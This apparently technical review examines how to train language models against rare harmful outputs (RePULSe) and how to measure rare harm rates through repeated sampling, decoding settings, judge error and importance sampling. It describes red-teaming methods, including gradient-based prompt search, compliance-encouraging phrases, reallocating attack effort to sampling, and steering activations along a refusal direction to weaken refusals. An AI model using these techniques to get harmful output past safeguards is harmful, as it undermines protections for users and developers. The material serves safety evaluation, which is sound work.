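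The measured attack success rate also depends on which model judges the responses. When the method was trained on responses written by the teacher, LLaMA's attack success rate on the PKU requests was 1.22% with GPT-4o as the judge and 3.00% with GLM-5.2. That difference is nearly as large as the one between forward and reverse KL on the same requests.

Both KLs in this comparison are averaged over text the student wrote. The forward KL over whole responses would be averaged over text the teacher wrote, so the experiment only tests the direction of the KL at each token. It also uses one response per request, so it provides little information about any request with a low harm rate. Qin and colleagues did not measure the variety of responses. The most reasonable reading is that reverse KL is modestly better for copying refusals from a safer teacher, not that mode-seeking training is safer in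 general.

### Why the training signal fades

All these methods except the teacher-written version learn from text that the model generates. Ordinary reward training directly lowers the probability of a harmful response only when the model samples that response. Otherwise, the probability falls only indirectly, because other responses gain probability or because the network generalises from similar ones. As training succeeds, the model samples harmful responses less often, so the direct signal weakens. With batches of 250 responses and a harm rate of 1 in 100,000, a harmful response appears about once in 400 batches.

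The softmax equation of Sinha and colleagues shows how much this slows training, even with no sampling noise. Suppose a prompt has one harmful response, with probability $h$ and reward 0, and one harmless response with reward 1. The harmful response's advantage is $-(1-h)$ and the harmless one's is $h$, so

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{h}{1-h} = -2h(1-h)$$

Once $h$ is small, the solution is approximately $h = 1/(2t)$, so each tenfold reduction in the harm rate takes ten times as long as the one before. Reducing the rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 takes 450 units of training time, and reducing it further to 1 in 10,000 takes another 4,500.

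Comparing whole next-token distributions, as Qin and colleagues do, makes training depend less on which tokens happen to be sampled, because it can correct the probability of a token that the model never drew. But the correction still shrinks roughly in proportion to the token's probability, and training doesn't cover the text that would have followed that token.

Weighting bad responses more heavily does not solve the problem either, because a weight has no effect on a response that never appears. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues therefore train a second language model to produce the bad responses, a method they call RePULSe (*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, 2025).

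### How RePULSe works

RePULSe defines a new distribution for each prompt, concentrated on responses that score badly but that the model could plausibly give:

$$\sigma(y) \propto q(y)\,e^{-\lambda r(y)}$$

Here $q$ is the model in training, $r$ is the reward and $\lambda$ sets how strongly low rewards count. At $\lambda = 5$, a response that scores three points lower than another has its weight relative to that response multiplied by about 3.3 million. A bad response with a probability of one in a million could then be as common under $\sigma$ as an ordinary one. Because $\sigma$ includes $q$, it changes as the model improves and continues to favor the bad responses that are still most likely.

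The update combines ordinary reward training with a term that lowers the probability of samples from $\sigma$. Training moves the parameters in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\big[(r(y)-b)\,\nabla\log q(y)\big] \;-\; c\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\sigma}\big[\nabla\log q(y)\big]$$

where $b$ is a baseline, such as the average reward, and $c$ sets the strength of the extra term. In the two-response example, if $\sigma$ falls almost entirely on the harmful response, the extra term lowers the log-odds of harm at a rate of about $2c$, however small $h$ is. At $c = 0.1$, each tenfold reduction takes at most about 11.5 units of time, instead of ten times as long as the last.

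Nobody can sample from $\sigma$ exactly, so a second model, the sampler, learns to approximate it during the same run. For each prompt, the sampler writes several responses. The algorithm weights each response by $q(y)\,e^{-\lambda r(y)}$ divided by the sampler's probability for it, then rescales the weights to add up to one. This approximation is rough because the main experiments use only four or five responses per prompt.

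Zhao and colleagues train the sampler with a mass-covering divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\sigma\,\|\,\text{sampler})$. Ordinary reward training for low scores would minimise the mode-seeking direction, and the sampler might then produce only one or two kinds of bad response. That could be acceptable for a model that only has to give one good answer, but here training doesn't suppress any kind of bad response that the sampler misses.

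A sampler trained with forward KL, a mass-covering divergence, can still lose variety when it learns from its own responses. If all its responses to a prompt are the same, the plain forward-KL update makes that response even more likely. Zhao and colleagues found that this feedback loop could make the sampler over-concentrate, so they subtract a second term from the update. This term averages to zero over many samples, which keeps the objective as forward KL, and it cancels the update when every response is identical. The plain update did about as well as the modified one in their toy experiment and worse in the realistic ones.

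### A harm rate that can be computed exactly

The toy experiment uses a very small language model, DistilGPT2, with one prompt ("This man is a") and two-token responses. A toxicity classifier provides the reward, and a response counts as bad if it contains a token from a short list, mostly swear words. Because the responses are so short, a program can go through every possible first token and add up the probability of a listed token in either position, which gives the exact harm rate without sampling.

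The probability of bad responses fell quickly under standard reward training and then barely changed. With RePULSe, it kept falling throughout training and ended much lower, while average reward was almost the same. This matches the prediction that the signal would fade. However, the responses were hardly useful text. Without a KL penalty, the trained model typically wrote "member member" or "contributor contributor", while the sampler wrote the same first words followed by a vulgar one.

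With a strong KL penalty, the responses became much more varied, and reducing harm below its level at the penalised optimum then required giving up some return, meaning reward minus the KL penalty. RePULSe still made bad responses less likely than reward training with extra penalties for low scores did, at a similar return.

### Results on chat models

Zhao and colleagues then trained two small chat models on 20,000 prompts, some adversarial and some ordinary. SmolLM-135M gave responses of up to 20 tokens, and Llama-3.2-1B gave responses of up to 100. A response counted as bad if the reward model scored it below −5 for SmolLM, where most scores fell between about −5 and 5, or below −7 for Llama, where most fell between about −10 and 10. They chose these strict thresholds after reading examples, so that most of the responses below them were clearly bad, even though this meant missing some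 milder ones.

For both models, RePULSe gave a better trade-off between average return and the probability of bad responses. For SmolLM, the advantage appeared where that probability was already low. The bad responses scored about as low as the worst 0.01% of SmolLM's responses and the worst 0.3% of Llama's, which suggests rates of roughly 1 in 10,000 and 3 in 1,000. Each SmolLM run was tested on 50,000 responses, so a rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean about five bad responses per run. Averaging ten runs makes the comparison more reliable. Both rates are still far higher than the one-in-a-million failure rate that motivates the method.

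RePULSe also seemed to make the models harder to attack. Zhao and colleagues used Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which searches for a string of tokens to add to a prompt, and then drew 1,000 responses to each modified prompt. They counted an attack as successful if any response was bad. Attacks succeeded less often against RePULSe models, but the test used only ten prompts, so each one changes a run's success rate by 10 percentage points.

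The same reward model supplied the training signal and classified responses as bad, so the results leave out any harm it did not detect. The experiments measured average return and this proxy for harm, but not the variety of harmless responses.

RePULSe takes about twice as much computation per step because both the model and the sampler have to generate responses. To account for this, Zhao and colleagues gave every method the same total number of samples, so RePULSe made half as many updates to the model. A SmolLM run took about two hours on one GPU, and a Llama run took a little over four hours on four GPUs, or about 16 GPU-hours.

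RePULSe's advantage depends on training until extra updates bring little benefit. With weaker KL penalties, training takes longer to converge, and RePULSe could beat the other methods at an equal number of updates but fell far short when those methods had twice as many. The main experiments used fairly strong penalties (coefficients of 0.2 and 2) so that training would nearly converge on a small budget.

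The method may also be harder to apply to larger models if they already produce very few bad responses, because the sampler would have little to learn from at the start and might need deliberate exploration to find such responses. A capable sampler would be dangerous if it leaked, since it is meant to produce the responses that developers want to prevent.

The fading signal also affects what testers should expect after ordinary reward training. In the standard runs, SmolLM gave only 20 responses to each training prompt over four passes through the data. A harm with a rate of 1 in 1,000 on one of those prompts had about a 2% chance of appearing even once in those responses, so any reduction in it had to come mostly from generalisation. Training most directly corrects the harms that appear often during training, which are also the harms a small red-team test would be most likely to find.

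## What repeated sampling can and cannot detect

A tester can measure a model's harm rate without knowing how its developers trained it. Suppose a prompt has a harm rate of $h$ under the settings of the test, and the tester draws $n$ independent responses. Let $X_i$ be 1 if response $i$ is harmful and 0 if it is not. Each $X_i$ equals $h$ on average, so the harmful share does too:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} X_i\right] = h$$

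Statisticians call such an estimate unbiased. The proof does not depend on the training divergence, because the tester samples from the distribution whose harm rate is being estimated. The result also holds for the average harm rate across a fixed set of prompts, if the tester samples the same number of responses to each prompt.

When a harm is rare, an estimate of its rate can be correct on average and still be far off in a single small test. At a harm rate of 1 in 10,000, about 90% of tests with 1,000 responses contain no harmful output, so their estimated rate is zero. The rest give an estimate of at least 0.1%, ten times the true rate. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) finds that estimates of failure start near zero with few samples and settle only after moderate repetition, and concludes that small tests systematically underestimate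 the risk. A typical small test does underestimate it, but the average over many small tests would still be correct.

The estimate is biased if the tester stops at the first harmful response and reports one divided by the number of samples drawn. At a true rate of 1 in 10,000, the estimate is about nine times too high on average.

### How many samples a rare harm needs

The chance that one response is harmless is $1-h$, so the chance that all $n$ are harmless is $(1-h)^n$. A test therefore catches the harm at least once with probability

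$$1-(1-h)^n \approx 1 - e^{-nh}$$

If 1 in 10,000 outputs is harmful, a test with 1,000 samples has a 9.5% chance of catching at least one, and it takes about 30,000 samples to raise that chance to 95%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates the chance that a test finds no harmful outputs for a range of test sizes. The smallest size below, 520, is the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests.

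| Harm rate | 520 samples | 2,100 samples | 10,000 samples | 100,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

The same formula gives an upper limit on the harm rate after a clean test, one that finds no harmful responses. Setting $(1-h)^n$ to 0.05 and solving for $h$ gives approximately $3/n$, because $-\ln 0.05$ is close to 3. This is the "rule of three", which Kaur credits to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. For a clean test of 1,000 samples, the limit is 0.3%, meaning that a model with any higher rate would fail at least 95% of such tests. If users then send the same prompt $N$ times, the clean test is compatible with up to $3N/n$ harmful responses. After 30,000 clean samples, this is up to 100 harmful responses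 per million queries.

Small tests are adequate for common harms, and Kaur objects to the view that safety benchmarks are close to worthless. At a harm rate of 1%, 299 samples give a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful response. Kaur also compares how strongly a clean result favours one harm rate over another twice as high. With 520 samples, a clean result multiplies the odds in favour of 0.5% over 1% by about 14. It multiplies the odds in favour of a rate of 1 in 20,000 over 1 in 10,000 by only 1.03, whereas a single harmful response would nearly double the odds of the higher rate.

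Kaur calculates that if a tester can draw at most 100,000 samples, a clean result can't even double the odds for harm rates below about 1.4 in 100,000, and concludes that such tests cannot certify safety at those rates. The 100,000-sample limit is an assumption about cost, and Angell and colleagues exceeded it by drawing 3.13 million responses from each of five small models. Ten times as many samples would lower the threshold only tenfold.

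Measuring the rate of harmful responses takes more samples than detecting one. If 10 of 10,000 responses are harmful, the 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from about 0.05% to 0.18%. To get the standard error down to a tenth of the rate, the tester needs about 100 harmful responses. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, that takes about a million samples.

*The Instability of Safety* recommends at least three samples per prompt to estimate the majority verdict, which is a different goal from detecting rare harms. The majority verdict from three responses matched the majority verdict from 20 about 95% of the time. But a prompt that draws a harmful response once in 20 tries still counts as safe by majority verdict. If a prompt draws a harmful response once in 10,000 tries, three samples would include one only 0.03% of the time.

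Another approach is to predict how many samples it will take for a harmful response to appear. If one response in a million is harmful, the first appears after a million samples on average, so sampling around ten responses per prompt will almost never produce one. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) therefore trains a model to predict a lower bound on the number of samples needed for new prompts.

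### Many samples from few prompts

Repeated samples from one prompt are independent, but they give no direct evidence about other prompts. Suppose the average harm rate over a large population of prompts is 1 in 10,000. If every prompt has that rate, 1,000 samples have a 9.5% chance of including a harmful response, however the tester divides them among prompts. Now suppose one prompt in 10,000 always produces a harmful response and the others never do. A tester who samples 1,000 prompts once each still has a 9.5% chance of finding one, but a tester who samples 10 prompts 100 times each has only a 0.1% chance.

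Benchmarks often contain families of similar prompts, which causes a milder version of the same problem. The usual correction divides the number of samples by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the family size and $\rho$ is the correlation between results within a family. Kaur calculates that with families of 25 prompts and a correlation of 0.1, the effective sample size is only about 29% of the nominal size.

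Published results often omit the data needed for these calculations. For Claude 2, an old model, Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 prompts drew a response more harmful than a standard refusal, with five responses sampled per prompt. According to Kaur, this puts the share of such prompts between 0.33% and 3.09%, but readers cannot calculate the share of such responses because the report counts only prompts. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) finds that developers also differ in what they count. One OpenAI result it examines covers repeated attempts at a single task, while the Anthropic and Google results count tasks that each allow many attempts. It also points out that a reported 0%, with no denominator or rounding rule, need not mean zero failures.

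### Ten thousand responses to each request

Besides the jump from 1.6% to 74% for Llama-3.1-8B, Angell and colleagues found jumps for their other four models. The table shows the share of their 313 requests that drew at least one harmful response, with the random samples taken at temperature 1.

| Model | One greedy response | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
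| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A request with a harm rate of 1 in 10,000 has a 63% chance of producing at least one harmful response in 10,000 samples. The right-hand column is therefore roughly the share of requests with a harm rate above 1 in 10,000. The pattern fits the theory that reward training with a KL penalty lowers the probability of harmful responses without reducing it to zero.

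The comparison changes both the decoding method, from greedy to random sampling, and the number of responses, from one to 10,000. *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Beyer, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) helps separate these effects by testing Llama-3.1-8B on 100 unmodified harmful requests from another benchmark. The model failed on 16% of them with one greedy response, 12% with one random response at temperature 1, and 71% with 1,000 random responses. Nearly all of the increase in Angell and colleagues' table is therefore probably due to the number of samples.

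More samples can also change which model looks safer. Llama-3.1-8B failed on fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B when Angell and colleagues took few samples, but on more requests after about 1,000 samples per request. This can happen if Llama has more requests with a low but non-zero harm rate. A person who can retry a request thousands of times would then have more success with Llama. The number of harmful responses across many users depends more on the average harm rate, which can't be determined from the number of requests each model failed on.

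About 82% of the requests drew no harmful response from Olmo-3-7B. For each of these requests, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.03% on the probability of a harmful response, and plain sampling can lower that limit only with more responses. Angell and colleagues developed an estimator for such cases that samples a deliberately less safe version of the model.

### Decoding settings change the harm rate

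The tester's samples come from the learned distribution only if the decoding settings leave it unchanged. Many programs apply a temperature $T$, which divides every token's score by $T$ before the softmax. This is equivalent to raising each token's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling. When there are only two possible tokens, the odds between them are raised to the same power:

$$\frac{h_T}{1-h_T} = \left(\frac{h}{1-h}\right)^{1/T}$$

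Suppose a single choice between two tokens determines whether the response is harmful, and the harmful token has a probability of 1 in 10,000 at temperature 1. Its probability rises to about 2 in 1,000 at temperature 1.5 and falls to about 2 in a million at 0.7. To have a 95% chance of seeing it, a tester would need about 1,400 samples at temperature 1.5 and about 1.5 million at 0.7.

Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose total probability reaches $p$ and sets the probability of the rest to zero. With $p = 0.95$, the harmless token reaches that total on its own, so the harmful one can never appear.

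These effects are much weaker if the harmful response is improbable because it depends on many small choices. The last column below is for ten two-way choices in a row, each with about a 40% chance of going the harmful way, which also gives about 1 in 10,000 overall.

| Decoding setting | Harm per million, one unlikely choice | Harm per million, ten 40% choices |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.7 | 1.9 | 33 |
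| Temperature 1, no cut-off | 100 | 100 |
| Temperature 1.5 | 2,150 | 224 |
| Temperature 1, top-p 0.95 | 0 | 100 |
| Greedy | 0 | 0 |

Cutting off tokens can therefore produce a more extreme form of the effect that people attribute to mode-seeking training. *Language Model Decoding as Direct Metrics Optimization* (Ji, Ke and colleagues, 2023) compares such methods to keeping the reverse KL from the original model finite, because the truncated distribution never produces anything the original model could not. In the example with one unlikely choice, the reverse KL is only 0.0001 nats, while the forward KL is infinite. Cutting off tokens during decoding can thus make a rare output impossible even for a model trained with forward KL.

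Raising the temperature does not always reveal more harm. Beyer and colleagues sampled 1,000 responses per request from Llama-3.1-8B without attacking the prompts, and found at least one harmful response for 61% of requests at temperature 0.7 and 71% at temperature 1. Success at eliciting harm peaked near temperature 1 and fell sharply above it because the text became incoherent. Greedy decoding does not prevent harm either, since it always produces the harmful response if the harmful tokens are the most likely. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps* reports failures in about 5.5% of responses at temperature 0.

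Testing at one sampling setting gives an unbiased estimate of the harm rate at that setting only. If a product uses top-p 0.95, testing it without a cut-off may reveal harms that its users can't encounter. If a service lets users choose the temperature, finding no harmful outputs at 0.7 is only weak evidence that temperature 1 is safe. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) tries to make refusals independent of temperature, so that a result at one temperature would apply at others.

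### Dividing effort between prompts and samples

A tester who wants to find a harm, without measuring how often it occurs, can search for prompts with a higher harm rate as well as draw more samples. The chance of detection depends on the product $nh$, so doubling the harm rate is worth as much as doubling the number of samples. Suppose the tester can afford $B$ responses, and each step of an automated prompt search costs as much as $c$ responses. After $t$ steps, the expected number of harmful responses is

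$$(B - ct)\,h(t)$$

where $h(t)$ is the harm rate of the best prompt so far. Another step is worthwhile only if it raises the harm rate by a larger factor than it reduces the remaining samples. With a budget of 1,000 responses and a cost of 92 per step, the first step has to raise the harm rate by at least 10%.

Beyer and colleagues found that existing automated attacks devote far too little computation to sampling. Most attacks that search for a prompt use nearly all their computation on the search and then test the result with one greedy response. In their measurements, one search step took as much computation as generating 35 to 392 responses. They tested five search methods on four models with up to 8 billion parameters, using 100 harmful requests. Moving computation from search to sampling achieved the same success rate with as little as a hundredth of the computation, or raised the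 success rate by up to 37 percentage points with the same computation. The approach that matched the original success rate with the least computation sampled 100 to 200 responses per prompt.

The search mostly made the models refuse less often. It did little to make their responses more harmful when they didn't refuse, and for several methods the later prompts were hardly better than the first.

Sampling more responses also reversed a safety ranking in these experiments. Under one of the attacks, Gemma 3 1B failed on 25% of requests with one response per request, compared with 32% for Llama 3.1 8B. With 50 responses, Gemma failed on 73% and Llama on 65%. If every request had the same harm rate, both models would have failed on nearly all requests with 50 responses, so harm rates must differ greatly between requests.

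Prompt search is still necessary when harmful responses are too rare to sample. In *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models*, Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty (2026) drew 64 ordinary samples per request from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and got a harmful response to 15% of requests. With 1,024 samples, the figure was 56%. Adding a short phrase that encourages compliance raised the 64-sample figure to 99%. The phrase exposes the weakness with far fewer samples, but the measured harm rate then applies to the modified prompt, not the original.

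### Sampling for variety

Most responses to a harmful request are near-identical refusals, so generating and judging all of them in full is wasteful. Hajra and colleagues developed Progressive Diverse Population Sampling (PDPS), which discards most responses early. It generates the first 64 tokens of 1,024 responses, then selects 256 to which the model assigns high probability and that differ from one another in meaning, as measured by the model's internal activations. It then extends these responses and selects again, until 16 complete ones remain, or 64 in another version.

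They tested four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on 100 requests from each of four benchmarks. The table shows the share of requests with at least one harmful response, averaged over all models and benchmarks.

| Complete responses | Ordinary sampling | PDPS |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 45% | 83% |
| 64 | 70% | 96% |

PDPS with 64 responses found harm for nearly as many requests as ordinary sampling did with 1,024 complete responses, and took 8% to 29% of the time. The comparison with 16 or 64 ordinary samples overstates the advantage of PDPS, because PDPS begins with 1,024 openings. If the opening determines whether a response is harmful, PDPS can find a harm only when one of those openings leads to it. At a harm rate of 1 in 10,000, that happens about 10% of the time. PDPS therefore saves computation and judging, but it doesn't detect harms much rarer than those 1,024 ordinary samples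 can detect.

The harmful share of the selected responses also does not estimate the harm rate, because the method favours unusual responses, so one harmful response out of 16 does not suggest a rate of 6%. Hajra and colleagues also added a fixed random string to every prompt under all the methods, so even their ordinary samples do not measure the harm rate of the original requests.

Selecting for variety relies on harmful responses differing in meaning from harmless ones. This is a reasonable assumption when the harmless response is a refusal, but less so when the harmful response resembles an ordinary helpful answer, such as medical advice with a subtle error. The method could discard such responses as duplicates.

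The harmful responses that PDPS finds may be useful for training. Hajra and colleagues trained a model against the harmful responses found by each method, then drew 64 ordinary samples per request. The share of requests with at least one harmful response fell from 75% to 36% after training with responses found by ordinary sampling, and to 24% after training with those found by PDPS. A more varied set of harmful examples partly addresses the problem that rare harms seldom appear in ordinary reward training.

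### When the judge errs more often than the model

All these counts depend on the judge. Let $s$ be the share of harmful responses that the judge catches and $f$ the share of harmless ones that it wrongly flags. The expected share of flagged responses is

$$hs + (1-h)f$$

If 1 in 10,000 responses is harmful, most flagged responses will be false positives even when the judge catches 90% of harmful responses and wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless ones. Such a judge flags about 0.11% of all responses, 11 times the true rate, and only 8% of those flags are correct.

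A tester could subtract the false positives, but this requires knowing $f$ with an error smaller than the harm rate. By the rule of three, showing that $f$ is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 known-harmless responses with no false flags. It is usually easier to have people read the flagged responses. In the example, 100,000 samples would produce about 109 of them.

Counting prompts with at least one flagged response makes false positives even more damaging. If $f$ is 0.1%, a model that never responds harmfully will appear to fail on 63% of prompts after 1,000 samples each, and on nearly all of them after 10,000. Angell and colleagues found that only 17.9% of requests to Olmo had any flag after 10,000 samples. If their judge had wrongly flagged Olmo's responses at the same rate for every request, that rate could not have been much above 2 in 100,000. False positives therefore didn't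 overwhelm the count for Olmo, although they could still account for many of the flags. The other models write differently, so this limit may not apply to them.

Human checks suggest that a large share of flags are wrong. Beyer and colleagues had two people grade 400 responses that the judge had flagged. The judge was correct on 59% of the flagged greedy responses, and on 54% in cases where it had flagged only one of many samples. Most of the successful attacks with 50 samples had several flagged responses, so correcting for false positives lowered those success rates only slightly.

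*A Coin Flip for Safety* also recommends collecting several flagged responses per request. If each flag has a 54% chance of being right and the errors are independent, five flags give a 98% chance that at least one response is harmful. But it also found requests on which several judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong, and for such a request five flags may be no better than one.

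The title of that study could sound too pessimistic. Its judges were right only slightly more than half the time, but people labelled only responses that another judge had already flagged, and these included few plain refusals, which are much easier to classify. The result is a reason for caution about judges' accuracy on borderline and unusual text, which heavy sampling and selection for variety both tend to produce.

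A language model acting as a judge can give different verdicts on the same response, so some of its errors are random. *The Great Pretender* (2026) proposes asking the judge several times and counting a response as harmful only if all the verdicts are harmful. If a judge wrongly flags a harmless response 10% of the time at random, requiring three harmful verdicts reduces this to 0.1%. It also reduces a 90% chance of catching a harmful response to 73%, and it doesn't help with a mistake that the judge makes every time.

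The choice of judge can change the result more than the choice of attack. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) describes a test that repeatedly sent unchanged harmful requests to a model. The success rate was 100% according to a check that only looked for refusal phrases, 50% according to a model judge, and about 42% according to an informal manual review. Repeated sampling found real harm, but less than half as much as the refusal-phrase check suggested. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) accordingly reports each judge's false-positive rate as well as its accuracy.

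Harms that the judge misses are harder to correct for. In both Beyer and colleagues' study and *A Coin Flip for Safety*, humans checked only flagged responses, so the checks don't estimate how many harmful responses the judges missed.

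## Estimating harm rates too small to count

Plain sampling takes about a million responses to measure a harm rate of 1 in 10,000 to within about 10%, and rarer harms take proportionally more. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that a rate of one in a billion takes about 100 billion responses. Several newer methods need far fewer responses to a given prompt. Some make harmful responses more common during the test, others spend more of the test on response openings that might lead to harm, and nearly all then correct the estimate for these changes. The corrected estimate can be exactly right on average and still leave out a whole kind of harm in almost every test.

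### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws responses from a substitute model, the proposal, which gives harmful ones more often than the model under test does. Each harmful response then counts with a weight that makes up for the difference. Let $q(y)$ be the probability of response $y$ under the model under test, $g(y)$ its probability under the proposal, and $H(y)$ equal to 1 if the judge marks $y$ as harmful and 0 otherwise. The estimate from $n$ responses is

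$$\hat h = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{q(y_i)}{g(y_i)}\,H(y_i)$$

and the ratio $q/g$ is the weight. The estimate is unbiased because the proposal's probabilities cancel:

$$\sum_y g(y)\,\frac{q(y)}{g(y)}\,H(y) = \sum_y q(y)\,H(y) = h$$

This works for any proposal that gives some probability to every harmful response the model under test can produce.

Suppose the harm rate is 1 in 10,000 and the proposal gives every harmful response 5,000 times its usual probability, so that half of its responses are harmful. Each harmful response then has a weight of 1/5,000, or 0.0002. A test with 1,000 samples would include about 500 harmful responses, giving an estimated harm rate of 500 × 0.0002 / 1,000, or 1 in 10,000. The standard error is about 3% of that rate. Plain sampling would need about 10 million responses to be as precise.

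The best possible proposal produces only harmful responses and keeps their relative proportions:

$$g^*(y) = \frac{q(y)\,H(y)}{h}$$

Every weight then equals $h$, so a single sample gives the right answer. Nobody can use this proposal, since its formula contains the unknown harm rate, but it shows what to aim for.

Real proposals fall short mostly because small differences in token probabilities compound. To find a weight, the tester runs both models over the same text and multiplies the ratios of their token probabilities. If the proposal gives each of 200 tokens a probability 5% higher than the model under test does, the weight is about 17,000 times smaller than if the two had agreed. Small differences in style can therefore make the weights vary so much that a few responses dominate the estimate.

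### Steering a model away from refusal

Angell and colleagues build their proposal by weakening the refusals of the model under test. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces vectors of numbers, its activations. The researchers averaged these over 128 harmful requests and over 128 harmless ones, and took the difference between the two averages as a "refusal direction". Subtracting part of what lies along this direction makes the model refuse less. With $r$ as the direction, scaled to length one, and $a$ as an activation vector, the change is

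$$a \;\leftarrow\; a - \lambda\, r\,(r \cdot a)$$

where $\lambda = 0$ leaves the model as it was and $\lambda = 1$ removes the direction completely. This takes no training.

A strongly steered model often complies, but it may word its answers differently from the original model, which makes the weights vary widely. Two adjustments bring it closer to the original. The first mixes the two models at every token, so that the next token's probability is $(1-\alpha)$ times the steered model's plus $\alpha$ times the original's. This guarantees that the proposal can produce everything the original can, but it helps little for long responses, because at $\alpha = 0.5$ a 200-token response could still have a weight of up to $2^{200}$, or about $10^{60}$.

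In the second adjustment, the steered model writes only the first few tokens and the model under test writes the rest. After the switch the two probabilities are the same, so only the opening affects the weight. This should work best when a response's first words largely determine whether it will be harmful, as they often do when the alternative is a refusal.

That leaves three settings to choose: the steering strength, the mixing share and the switching point. Angell and colleagues use the cross-entropy method, which picks the settings that minimise the forward KL from the ideal proposal:

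$$\mathrm{KL}(g^*\,\|\,g) = -\frac{1}{h}\sum_y q(y)\,H(y)\,\log g(y) + \text{constant}$$

Only the sum depends on the proposal, so the tester can compare settings without knowing $h$. The researchers drew responses from a random mix of candidate proposals, weighted the responses, and computed the sum for every combination of settings on a grid. They did this with a tenth of the benchmark's requests, then used one proposal for all the requests.

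Forward KL is suitable here because it is mass-covering, and RePULSe trains its sampler with it for the same reason. But in practice the sum includes only harmful responses that were sampled. If none of the candidates produces some kind of harm, that harm doesn't affect the choice.

For most StrongREJECT requests, 1,000 samples from the chosen proposal gave about the same harm rate as 10,000 plain samples. Overall, Angell and colleagues report needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and they estimated rates near 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. They also tested ordinary but leading questions, 20 for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and 20 for hallucination (making up facts). One question was about the mating habits of the Pacific tree octopus, which does not exist. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger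 for the rarer behaviour.

These checks cover only harm rates large enough to measure with 10,000 plain samples, and the researchers left out requests for which plain sampling found no harmful responses. Nobody has checked much smaller estimates, such as the 5 × 10^-12 they give for one request to Phi-4. It is safest to read that number as the total probability of the harmful responses that the proposal covered.

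Another experiment gives evidence that the method can compare wordings. For each of 100 requests, Angell and colleagues drew 100 plain responses to the original wording and 100 to the rewording with the highest estimated harm rate. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful response to 11% of the original wordings and 61% of the rewordings. For Phi-4 the figures were 5% and 31%.

The method needs access to the model's activations, which outsiders rarely have for the most capable models. The tests also covered only single exchanges with models that answer without reasoning first. Angell and colleagues show that the same formula applies to reasoning models if the weight includes the probability of the reasoning as well as the answer. But the weight is a product over tokens, and reasoning could add thousands of them, so the weights would probably vary far more.

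Importance sampling also doesn't remove the judge's false positives. The proposal from the first example produces an ordinary refusal about half as often as the tested model does, so each refusal has a weight of about 2. If the judge wrongly flags one refusal among 1,000 samples, the estimate rises by 0.002, or 20 times the true harm rate. Such mistakes are at least easy to find, because very few flagged responses have large weights and a person can read them all.

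### A proposal that misses half the harm

The first example assumed that the proposal raises the probability of every harmful response by the same factor. Suppose instead that a prompt can produce two kinds of harmful response, each with a rate of 1 in 10,000, so the total harm rate is 2 in 10,000. A lopsided proposal produces the first kind with probability 0.5 and the second with probability 1 in 1,000,000. The weights are 0.0002 for the first kind and 100 for the second.

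A test with 1,000 samples has a 99.9% chance of containing no response of the second kind. Such a test typically contains about 500 of the first kind and gives an estimate of about 1 in 10,000, which is half the true rate. The standard error calculated from the samples is only about 3% of the estimate, so the estimate looks precise. About one test in a thousand does contain a response of the second kind, which adds 100/1,000 to the estimate and raises it to about 10%, or 500 times the true rate. The average estimate over all possible tests equals the true rate, but almost all individual tests give estimates far from it.

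An even proposal, which gives each kind with probability 0.05, produces only a fifth as many harmful responses as the lopsided one. But each harmful response has a weight of 0.002, and 1,000 samples usually give the total harm rate to within about 10%. A proposal's quality is therefore poorly measured by how often it produces harm.

The usual warning signs don't help here. Testers often compute an effective sample size, which falls when a few large weights dominate:

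$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

where $w_i$ are the weights of the harmful samples. In the lopsided case, all 500 or so harmful samples have the same weight, so the effective sample size is a perfect 500. Yang and colleagues make the same point in general terms: this measure can stay high however badly the proposal covers the harmful responses nobody has seen.

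Agreement between two proposals doesn't prove that the estimate is right either. A second proposal with the opposite bias would also give an estimate of 1 in 10,000. The tester can solve this problem by pooling all 2,000 samples and treating them as draws from an equal mixture of the two proposals. The mixture produces each kind of harmful output with a probability of about 0.25, so the weights become 0.0004 and the estimate is 2 in 10,000.

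Steering a model away from refusal could plausibly produce a proposal that covers some harms much better than others. It makes open compliance more common, but there is no obvious reason it would make subtle errors in medical advice more common, since refusal has little to do with such errors. A tester can look for gaps like this by collecting harmful responses from other sources, such as human red-teamers or user reports, and computing their weights. A very large weight indicates a kind of harm that the proposal hardly covers.

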